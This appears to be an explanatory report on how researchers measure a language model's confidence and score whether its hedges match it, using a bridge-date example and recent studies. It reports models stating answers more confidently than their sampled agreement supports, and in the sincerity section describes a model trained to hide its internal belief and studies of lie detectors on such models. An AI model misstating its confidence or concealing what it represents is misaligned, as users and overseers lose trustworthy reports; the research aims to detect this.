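An evaluator needs a numerical measure of a model's confidence to decide whether "Probably 1931" overstates it. The bridge example used the share of repeated answers that agree, 12 out of 20. Researchers also use the probabilities a model assigns to words, the confidence it states when asked, and patterns in its internal activity. These methods can give different numbers for the same answer.

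### Token probabilities

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can make a simple estimate of a model's confidence from the probabilities the model computes for the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The evaluator asks for a single letter, reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescales them to add up to 1. If 1931 is option B and its rescaled probability is 0.6, the model's estimated confidence in 1931 is 0.6.

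Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might give "1931" a probability of 0.35 and spread another 0.25 over replies like "It opened in 1931". Counting only the short form would give a confidence of 0.35 instead of 0.60.

Keeling and Street consider measuring a model's confidence by asking it a yes-or-no question and adding up the probabilities it gives to "yes", "sure", "absolutely" and other equivalents. But the model also gives some probability to words such as "probably" and "perhaps", and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change these probabilities.

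### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling avoids this problem because the evaluator compares the answers' meanings. Yona and colleagues generate 20 more answers to each question and have another model, Gemini Ultra, judge whether each one contradicts the original. They also labelled 100 examples themselves, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's.

A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If 12 of 20 replies give 1931 and the other eight give 1934, the entropy is 0.67. If those eight each name a different year, the entropy is 1.50, although agreement with 1931 is 0.6 in both cases. Entropy measures the model's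 uncertainty about the question as a whole, so a hedge on one answer should instead match agreement, which measures the model's support for that answer.

Measured confidence also depends on the rule for comparing the meanings of answers. "Spring 1931" implies "1931", but not the reverse, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other would treat them as different. Yona and colleagues' test would not, because the two answers don't contradict each other.

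### How much can 20 answers show?

Twenty answers are a small sample. If the model would give 1931 in 60% of its replies in the long run, the share in any batch of 20 would still vary by chance. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 0.39 to 0.81.

Typical readers take "maybe" to mean a probability of 0.4 or 0.5 and "probably" to mean 0.7 or 0.75. All of these values fall inside that interval, so an evaluator with 20 replies can't tell which word fits this answer. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would take about 370 replies. Even 20 identical answers leave some doubt, because a model that gives 1931 only 86% of the time will still give it in all 20 replies about 5% of the time.

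Errors in the confidence estimates mostly cancel when averaged over hundreds of questions, but not in a faithfulness score that adds up the size of each gap between wording and confidence. Even if "probably" expressed exactly the right confidence of 0.6, an estimate from 20 replies would be off by about 0.09 on average, and that error would count as a fault in the wording.

### Stated numbers and probes

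The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. But the model generates the number by the same partly random process as the rest of its text, so it might write 75% once and 90% the next time. Keeling and Street conclude that one such report can't directly reveal a credence, though the distribution of many reports might. A model's stated numbers can also conflict with its behavior. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model stated for its choices differed from those its actual choices implied.

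A probe is a small, separate model that takes some of a language model's internal activity as input, usually the list of numbers the language model computes while processing a statement. Researchers typically train the probe on statements they have labelled true or false, until it can predict the label from the activity alone. Given "The bridge opened in 1931", it might output 0.6.

It is hard to know what the probe has detected. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two such methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that one method had been trained without any negated statements. On a set of common facts, adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" cut its accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some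 training on other negations. A probe may also detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being easy to verify online.

| Estimate | What it measures | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours particular words | The model's word probabilities | One run |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | How often answers with the same meaning recur | Usually only the text | Often 10 or 20 replies, plus a way to compare them |
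| Stated number | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | Only the text | A few extra words |
| Probe | Whether internal activity resembles the activity for statements labelled true | Internal activations | One run, plus labelled examples and training |

The choice of method often depends on what evaluators can access. Terranova and colleagues note that companies often don't release word probabilities for their most advanced models, which leaves outside evaluators with repeated sampling and the model's own numerical confidence ratings.

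### How the signals compare

Terranova and colleagues compared all of these signals except probes in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and took ten samples per question. Token probabilities had the best factual calibration, followed by agreement among samples, then hedges, then stated numbers. The models favoured multiples of five when stating a number. In both hedges and numbers, they sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in the chosen answer, although the most likely of four options should have a probability of at least 25%.

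Asking for a hedge also seems to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter, but 0.28 when it was given examples of hedged answers and produced a hedge along with the letter.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made token probabilities and agreement generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. However, it improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers. Terranova and colleagues attribute this improvement to the models' learning to follow instructions and produce structured answers.

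The ranking may not hold for open questions like the one about the bridge. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, the average probability of the words in a reply had a calibration error of 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges. They explain that in free text, word probabilities partly reflect fluency. But both signals were poorly calibrated and barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Terranova and colleagues didn't test agreement among samples in this setting, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done better.

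Liang and colleagues classify such methods by the stage of the model's computation at which they observe uncertainty. They distinguish four stages:

- the updates that individual components make to the model's internal state
- that internal state itself, which most probes use
- the probabilities of the next token
- the meanings of the finished answers, where they place semantic entropy and stated confidence

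A language model's component updates determine its internal state, which determines its token probabilities, which in turn determine how likely it is to give an answer with a particular meaning. Each stage loses some information. To measure this loss, researchers trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a classifier that used the meanings of 20 sampled answers scored 0.871, where 0.5 is chance. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.884, adding the internal state raised it to 0.908, and adding component updates raised it only to 0.910. Access to the model's internals therefore helped a little, mostly with answers that were confident but wrong.

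Both studies evaluate a signal by how well it predicts whether an answer is correct. That is the right standard for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but it can't show which signal best measures the model's own confidence, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

### Is any of these numbers a credence?

Unlike a person's credence, the agreement rate depends on settings the evaluator controls. The most important is temperature, which determines how strongly the model's random choice of tokens favours the most likely ones. At temperature T, the model chooses a token of original probability p with probability proportional to p^(1/T).

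Suppose the model can give only two answers, each one token long, and at a temperature of 1 the probability is 0.6 for 1931 and 0.4 for 1934. The probability of 1931 rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at a temperature of 2. Near 0, the model answers 1931 almost every time. Another common setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. With a share of 50%, only 1931 would remain, and all 20 replies would be the same.

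Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary choice, because it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. They add that this only removes a distortion and doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

Measured confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested models on 7,731 facts, wording each statement in five ways. It averaged the model's confidence in an answer over the five versions, counting a version as zero if it led to a different answer. For every model, this average was better calibrated than confidence from a single wording. Part of the improvement comes from the models being overconfident, since disagreement between versions lowers the average. But there would be little disagreement if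 a model's confidence depended on the fact rather than the wording.

Agreement can also overstate a model's confidence. A model may repeat a popular misconception in all 20 replies without being sure of it. Liang and colleagues describe a maths question where a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

Instruction tuning raises a similar problem. If it changed the bridge result from 12 out of 20 to 19 out of 20 without teaching the model anything about bridges, the model would answer more consistently but have the same evidence. One could say that its credence rose for no good reason, or that it stayed at 0.6 and the training changed only how the model answers. Counting replies can't show which description is right. Instruction tuning also weakens the case for a temperature of 1, because the tuned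 model's probabilities no longer simply estimate which word comes next in ordinary text.

### Do language models have credences at all?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might represent which claims are true because doing so could make text easier to predict. They say the objection that models only predict the next word confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful.

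Keeling and Street consider whether credences, or degrees of confidence, best explain what models can do. Probes can predict better than chance whether statements are true, so models' internal states contain some information about truth. But the same result could arise if the models had some other attitude, such as a desire, whose strength happened to follow the truth. It also doesn't show that the models represent degrees of confidence. A model's own claim to be 60% sure is poor evidence of its confidence, because training teaches models to imitate people who say such things.

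For human subjects, researchers can offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts, which gives people a reason to reveal what they really think. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They therefore look for beliefs inside the model and propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about facts the model can be expected to know.
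- **Coherence:** if it gives 0.6 to "The bridge opened in 1931", it should give 0.4 to the negation, and about the same value to a paraphrase.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way for bridges as for chemistry.
- **Use:** it should help determine what the model writes.

The probes that failed on negated sentences failed the second requirement.

Newer behavioural evidence is more favourable. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models' answers pass its checks for consistent beliefs more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number could explain a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. The cases concerned kidney disease, a party game in which players look for a hidden werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether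 to test the patient or take a bet.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable and often required better odds when the same decision was presented as a bet.

For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Stated numbers did poorly in Terranova and colleagues' study, but that study used smaller models and compared the numbers with the facts, while Smolin and Wilder compared them with the model's own decisions. A stated number can match how a model acts even if it poorly predicts whether the model is right.

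*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Suppose a model states a 30% risk of kidney disease for two groups of patients, but recommends testing mainly for the group that turns out to have it. Its decisions must then draw on information that its stated probability leaves out, so if it is choosing rationally, 30% can't be its real credence.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief depends on its reasoning. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If 20 replies about the bridge each begin with fresh reasoning, the 0.6 may average over conversations in which the model was nearly certain and others in which it wasn't. A hedge that matches the average could then misstate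 the model's confidence in the conversation the user saw.

If having a belief just means behaving as the belief predicts, these results are good evidence that the most capable models have credences, at least for decisions like these. Keeling and Street argue that scientists usually mean something stronger, a mental state that causes the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. It seems reasonable to call the pattern in a capable model's decisions a "credence", but not to assume that the agreement rate on one question measures it.

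### What a behavioural estimate cannot support

Even if a measured confidence of 0.6 only describes 20 sampled replies, "Probably 1931" can still accurately indicate what the model would say if the user asked again. The evaluator should sample at the settings users have, because those settings determine the replies users would get. A claim that a model overstates its confidence by 0.1 means little without the temperature and prompt used.

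The estimate can't establish whether a model is sincere, because sincerity depends on what the speaker believes. If only four of a model's 20 replies give 1931, "Probably 1931" misdescribes its behaviour, but calling the model insincere also requires inferring what it believes from those replies.

The same gap can hide dishonesty. Suppose training has taught a model to answer "1931" every time, although it internally represents 1934 as the right year. All 20 replies agree, so an unhedged "1931" looks perfectly faithful.

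Other methods don't yet reliably catch such cases. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which showed up in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on token probabilities or internal activations did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. A detector based on the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. It would help less with a model whose reasoning didn't mention 1934.

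## How is the gap between wording and confidence scored?

If a model gives 1931 in 12 of 20 replies, an evaluator can take 0.6 as its confidence in that date. To score the reply "Probably 1931", the evaluator also needs a number for how sure the words sound and a rule for comparing the two numbers. Most studies of faithful calibration use the rule that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### The score for one reply

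The rule treats a reply as a list of claims. For each claim, the evaluator takes the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps over all n claims:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

A score of 1 means the wording of every claim matches the model's confidence in it. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a probability of 0.7, a typical value in the surveys, and "a slight chance" to mean 0.2. The three replies about the bridge then score as follows.

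| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Probably 1931" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "There is a slight chance it was 1931" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The score ignores the direction of the error, so a reply that overstates the model's confidence scores the same as one that understates it by the same amount. To find out whether a model mostly overstates or understates its confidence, an evaluator has to keep the sign of each error.

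Averaging over claims can also hide a large gap in one of them. Suppose a longer reply states nine facts about the bridge that the model repeats every time, then adds without hedging that it opened in 1931. The gaps are nine zeros and one 0.4, so the reply scores 0.96, although it overclaims the date as much as the bare answer "1931" does. Yona and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using questions with short answers, which usually contain a single claim.

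### Putting a number on the words

Researchers can't run a survey on every reply, so they use another language model as a judge. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, which they also used to check their sampled answers for contradictions. They gave it a few worked examples and asked it to extract the claim from a reply and rate the claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, using only the reply.

Their equation correctly defines confidence as 1 minus the share of samples that contradict the claim. The sentence introducing it mistakenly describes confidence as the share that contradict the claim, which would give 0.4 for the bridge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes confidence as the rate at which sampled responses don't contradict the claim.

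Later studies adapted the procedure to longer replies, whose claims may differ in number and order from one sample to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) compare each sentence with each whole sampled reply. They count half a contradiction when the judge answers neither yes nor no. If 12 replies agreed on 1931, six contradicted it and two received unclear verdicts, the model's confidence would be 0.65. Yona and colleagues' rule would give 0.7 if their judge found no contradiction in the two unclear replies.

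Liu and Cohan tested eight models as judges by comparing their ratings of the decisiveness of 800 texts with average human ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.68, while GPT-5's was only 0.55. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared much more accurate on sentences built around one common hedge. Its average rating for "probably" was 0.68, close to the median of 0.70 in the University of Illinois survey. Its ratings are therefore roughly right for familiar phrases but less dependable for whole passages, where tone and several hedges may combine.

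Scores also depend on the scale behind the ratings. Eikema and colleagues match "likely" to a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, while the Illinois respondents put it at 0.70. A model that uses "likely" at a confidence of 0.6 is therefore faithful on the first scale but off by 0.1 on the second. Small differences between studies' scores may come from the judges.

### From one reply to a whole test

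Averaging the faithfulness of all a model's answers gives a score that Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation (MFG). Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how confident the model is.

Suppose a model never hedges. Each answer then has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals the model's confidence in it, and the MFG is the model's average confidence. If 90 of its 100 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the other ten have a confidence of 0.05, the model scores 0.86. On harder questions, where half the answers fall at each level, it scores 0.5, even though it speaks the same way in both tests.

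Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, removes most of this effect. The evaluator sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages the faithfulness within each bin, then averages the bins, giving each the same weight. In both tests above, the model scores 0.95 in the top bin and 0.05 in the bottom one, so the average of those two bins is 0.5 whether the bottom one holds ten answers or fifty.

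This measure is fairer for comparing models, but it gives rare cases a lot of weight. In the easier test, ten doubtful answers have as much influence as 90 confident ones. MFG is the better measure of how faithful a typical reply is.

Both scores leave out questions that the model declines to answer, because "I don't know" contains no claim to compare. In Yona and colleagues' tests, models declined about 1% of questions under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. A model that declines exactly when it is unsure may be behaving well, but neither score measures this.

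### What does a score of 0.5 mean?

A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on cMFG, but some other models whose wording is unrelated to their confidence score differently. Papers that use cMFG usually treat 0.5 as the score for all such models.

Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness, d, and its confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The gap grows steadily on either side of d, so the average gap is the area of two triangles, d²/2 + (1 − d)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives

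cMFG = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

A model that never hedges has d = 1 and scores 0.5. A model that starts every answer with "maybe," which readers interpret as 0.5 confidence, scores 0.75, even though the user can't tell from the hedges which answers it is more confident in.

| How the model words its answers | Does the wording depend on confidence? | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always flat (1.0) | No | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness picked at random between 0 and 1 | No | 0.67 |
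| Always "probably" (0.7) | No | 0.71 |
| Always "maybe" (0.5) | No | 0.75 |
| Exactly backwards (1 minus confidence) | Yes | 0.50 |
| Always halfway between its confidence and 1 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Exactly matched | Yes | 1.00 |

The papers' descriptions of the score don't match these figures. Yona and colleagues say that always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness should both score 0.5. The first does, but the second scores two thirds if every level is equally likely. It scores 0.5 only for particular kinds of randomness, such as tossing a coin between total certainty and total denial. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, assign 0.5 to "random or constant" expressed confidence, but a constant level scores 0.5 only at the two extremes. Liu and Cohan also give 0.5 as the score when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence.

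Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case for a faithfulness score, but they also reserve 0 for wording that runs opposite to confidence. If a model's confidence is evenly distributed from 0 to 1 and its wording reverses it, expressing 0.9 confidence when the model has 0.1 and 0.1 when it has 0.9, the average score is 0.5. With the same distribution, no choice of wording can bring the average below 0.25.

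The more useful threshold is 0.75, because a model can't beat it by always using the same hedge. Choosing hedges at random doesn't help either, since the expected score is just an average of the individual hedges' scores. A cMFG above 0.75 is therefore evidence that the wording responds to the model's confidence. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 isn't enough to show this, because a model could achieve it by learning to put "probably" in front of everything.

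A score of 0.75 or less doesn't prove that the hedges are uninformative, either. The model in the sixth row gets the same score as the model that hedges every answer with "maybe". It always overclaims, but its wording gets stronger whenever its confidence rises, so a user who knew that it overclaims could still learn a lot from its hedges. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator can plot decisiveness against confidence, as Yona and colleagues do for two of their best results, or report the correlation.

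With 20 samples per question, sampling error alone would limit a model with perfectly matched hedges to a score of about 0.93, so there is less room for improvement above 0.75 than there seems to be.

### Does cMFG* fix the baseline?

Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper also criticises how cMFG handles empty bins. If a model's confidence never falls below 0.6, the six lowest bins are empty and the evaluator has to assign them a value. Assigning 0.5 gives a perfectly faithful model a score of only 0.7, the average of four bins at 1 and six at 0.5.

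Their replacement, cMFG*, works only within the range of confidence the model shows. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into equal-sized groups, so that no group is empty, then weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers. The perfectly faithful model now scores 1. The change can be large in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.54 on cMFG and 0.70 on cMFG*.

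However, uninformative hedges can still score well on cMFG*. If a model's confidence runs from 0 to 1, putting "maybe" before every answer still scores 0.75. If confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.8, and one that always uses the same phrase, which readers hear as 0.8, scores 0.9. In general, the best constant wording over a range from a to b scores 1 − (b − a)/4. The narrower a model's range, the higher it can score without its wording carrying any information, so part of the difference between two models on cMFG* may just reflect their ranges.

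Another odd effect of the weighting is that a score may barely fall when a model starts hedging needlessly in most of the replies users see. Suppose that 600 of a model's 1,000 answers have a confidence of exactly 1, and the rest range from 0 to 0.95. With ten groups of 100, five of the top six groups have zero width, and all 600 answers receive 2.5% of the weight. If the model used to state these answers flatly and now begins each with "maybe", its MFG falls by 0.3, its cMFG by at most 0.05, and its cMFG* by about 0.01.

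It would help if evaluators calculated what the best single hedge would score on the same answers and reported how far the model beat it. That comparison works for all three measures and needs no new data.

### When readers disagree about the hedge

All of these scores reduce a hedge to one number. If half the readers interpret a phrase as 0.3 and half as 0.9, its average decisiveness is 0.6. The phrase then seems to match a confidence of 0.6 perfectly, although every reader is off by 0.3.

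*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* represents the wording of a whole reply as a Beta distribution, which preserves the disagreement among readers. The sum of the distribution's two parameters, α + β, is called the concentration and is higher when readers agree more closely. In the experiments, the readers were three small language models, each of which rated a reply three times.

The paper's measure, Faithfulness Divergence, asks how much the truth should surprise someone whose beliefs follow that curve. The evaluator checks the claim against the correct answer and updates the curve, adding 1 to α if the claim is right or 1 to β if it is wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives the size of the change. Multiplying by the concentration makes an error count for more when readers agreed on what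 they heard:

Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve)

Lower values are better. For the bridge, suppose each reply has a concentration of 20 and the flat answer has an average reading of 0.95.

| Reply | Curve | Divergence if 1931 is wrong | Divergence if 1931 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | Beta(19, 1) | 7.96 | 0.03 |
| "Probably 1931" | Beta(14, 6) | 1.12 | 0.21 |
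| "There is a slight chance it was 1931" | Beta(4, 16) | 0.12 | 1.90 |

Because the bridge opened in 1934, "a slight chance" scores best. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence of 0.6. Despite its name, Faithfulness Divergence compares wording with the facts, so it can give a good score to a reply that badly misreports the model's confidence. According to the paper, a response should express the model's actual uncertainty, and the measure shows how far it falls short. But the formula can't show this when that uncertainty doesn't match the facts.

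The measure can also reward underclaiming on average. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it uses a certain phrase, and the concentration is again 20. The average divergence is 0.48 if readers hear the phrase as 0.8, which matches the model's accuracy, but 0.39 if they hear it as 0.7. The paper acknowledges that the measure is not a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives a speaker her best expected score when she states the probability she actually holds. It recommends using the measure alongside calibration scores for diagnosis, not as a training target.

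Agreement among readers also affects the score less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Confident wrong answers scored 2.93 when the ratings agreed closely and 0.49 when they didn't, but readers also rated the first set as more confident, at 0.81 on average against 0.66. With the average fixed at 0.7, raising the concentration from 2 to 20 increases the divergence for a wrong answer only from 0.81 to 1.12.

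Using a curve is still a good idea. To test faithful calibration, an evaluator could measure the average distance between readers' interpretations and the model's confidence of 0.6. The phrase that some readers take to mean 0.3 and others 0.9 would then score 0.7 instead of 1.

### Does the model follow its own usage?

A model may get a low faithfulness score because its hedges are unrelated to its confidence, or because it uses them consistently but in its own way. Liu and Cohan designed a measure to distinguish the two cases.

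A hedge's marker internal confidence is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, on a given set of questions. If a model writes "perhaps" in four sentences and its confidence in them is 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the marker internal confidence of "perhaps" is 0.9. Liu and Cohan discard sentences with more than one marker and ignore markers that appear fewer than ten times.

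An average alone doesn't show whether a model uses a marker consistently. A model that used "perhaps" equally often at 0.8 and at 1.0 would also average 0.9. Liu and Cohan therefore calculate each marker's average on one set of questions, then measure how far the confidence behind new uses of the marker departs from that average, both on similar questions and on a different task. They also measure how much a marker's average shifts between tasks, how far apart different markers' averages are, and whether the markers keep the same order from task to task. Their last two measures show whether the averages rise and fall with the model's accuracy and with its cMFG.

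These checks have to be read together. If a model picked hedges at random, its average confidence would be about the same for every marker. If its confidence was also nearly always close to 0.9, those averages would accurately predict its confidence when it used the markers again, and the model would look consistent. Only the similarity of the averages would show that its hedges were unrelated to its confidence.

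The ranking check can also mislead, because a model may separate hedged from unhedged answers without distinguishing among hedges. Liu and Cohan count the absence of a hedge as a marker, and when they left it out, the agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39. They also measure spread relative to the average, so a variation of 0.1 counts four times as much for a marker averaging 0.2 as for one averaging 0.8.

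Marker internal confidence doesn't measure how readers interpret hedges, so a model could do well on every check and still mislead nearly all its readers. The measure is more useful for diagnosing the problem. If a model consistently uses "perhaps" when its confidence is 0.9, a developer could replace the word with "very likely" and close most of the gap. That fix wouldn't work if the model used "perhaps" as often at 0.3 as at 0.9, because no single replacement would be accurate at both levels.

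## Do current models sound surer than they are, and why?

If a model answers "1931" without a hedge but gives that answer in only 12 of 20 replies to the same question, it sounds surer than it is. In studies published up to June 2026, models still did this, and no prompt reliably stopped them. But the same models also hedge claims they are confident about, so hedging more often wouldn't be enough to fix the mismatch.

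### Flat answers in 2023 and 2024

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions consists of questions from real users. With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models hedged. Even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 confidence on PopQA, so its unhedged answers overstated its confidence by about 0.2 on average. The models' cMFG scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 of a model that never hedges.

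Asking the models to hedge when they were unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered its PopQA score to 0.53, though examples helped GPT-4, which reached 0.63. Even 0.70 is below the 0.75 that a model could get by starting every answer with "maybe". The hedges correlated only weakly with the models' confidence. Models hedged some answers they were confident in and stated some they were unsure of without hedging.

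*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models between June and November 2023, using 284 multiple-choice questions and 49 different prompts. Under the plainest prompt, only 5% of replies contained any epistemic marker, meaning a phrase that signals certainty or doubt. Prompts that asked for signs of certainty raised this to 65%. Across all the other prompts, strengtheners such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of replies and hedges in only 14%.

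Answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time, and answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time. The wording therefore carried some information about accuracy, but a user who relied on every answer with a strengthener would have been wrong nearly half the time.

### Scores for newer models

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported scores for GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models on ten sets of questions. They used a specialised prompt that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty, and scored the replies with cMFG*, the version of the measure that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. They also tested two small open models with and without the prompt.

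| Model | Specialised prompt? | Average cMFG* | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 did worst on PopQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions like the one about the bridge. It scored 0.77 on its best set.

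The prompt raised the average scores of both open models, but most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from one set of questions, where its score rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Its average on the other nine sets rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. Both models also answered slightly fewer questions correctly with the prompt.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.70 isn't comparable to the best score from 2024, which was also 0.70. The 2024 score was the highest among many combinations of model, prompt and dataset, while Gemini's is an average over ten datasets on a different measure. These scores therefore don't show how much models have improved since 2024. None of these studies cover the models OpenAI and Google have released since June 2026.

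A low score could come from overclaiming or underclaiming. Liu and colleagues found that the open models' wording matched their confidence worst when confidence was low. At a confidence of 0.1, wording can be too strong by up to 0.9 but too weak by at most 0.1, so large errors at that level must be overclaims.

### Reasoning models that sound less sure than they are

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive each step sounded and compared that score with the model's confidence in the step. To measure confidence by agreement, they restarted the reasoning ten times from just before a step and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original.

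QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, sounded less sure than it was. The wording of its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.63, while its average confidence, measured by agreement, was 0.76. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a smaller model, was close to balanced, with 0.72 for decisiveness and 0.68 for confidence.

Both models seem much too sure given how often they are right. On very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B got 6% of the answers right, yet its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68. Its average confidence, measured by agreement, was 0.65, so its wording matched its confidence fairly closely, and the main problem was that its confidence was too high.

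Gani and colleagues also used two measures based on token probabilities, one of which carries doubt forward from earlier steps. For QwQ-32B, the average on all three measures was higher than the average confidence expressed in the wording. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the three averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.77, so whether the model overclaims depends on the measure. The level of one token-based measure is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers divide the raw value by 8 and cap the result at 1.

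The measures differed even more on whether wording becomes more decisive as confidence rises. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the simpler token-based measure but only 0.10 with agreement. An evaluator who used only one of these measures could therefore conclude either that wording tracks confidence fairly well or that it barely does.

The prompts that had helped ordinary models left the reasoning models' average cMFG* about where it was, although they did improve accuracy.

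These results are about the reasoning, which users may not read. A model could write "wait, that may be wrong" several times in its reasoning and then answer "1931" with no hedge, so someone who reads only the answer would see no sign of doubt.

### Do models distinguish between their own hedges?

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model uses hedges consistently by its own standard. They prompted the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge.

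Within a single task, these averages predicted the confidence behind new uses of a marker fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Across tasks, the average error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned how much confidence "probably" reflects in GPT-5's answers about history couldn't safely assume the same for its answers about maths.

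The order of the markers was more stable. If "almost certainly" went with higher confidence than "possibly" on one task, it usually did on others. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. It also fell from 0.79 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

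Most of these models distinguish between answers that need a hedge and answers that don't, but they are much less consistent about which hedge to use. Whether an answer is hedged at all matters more to a reader than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

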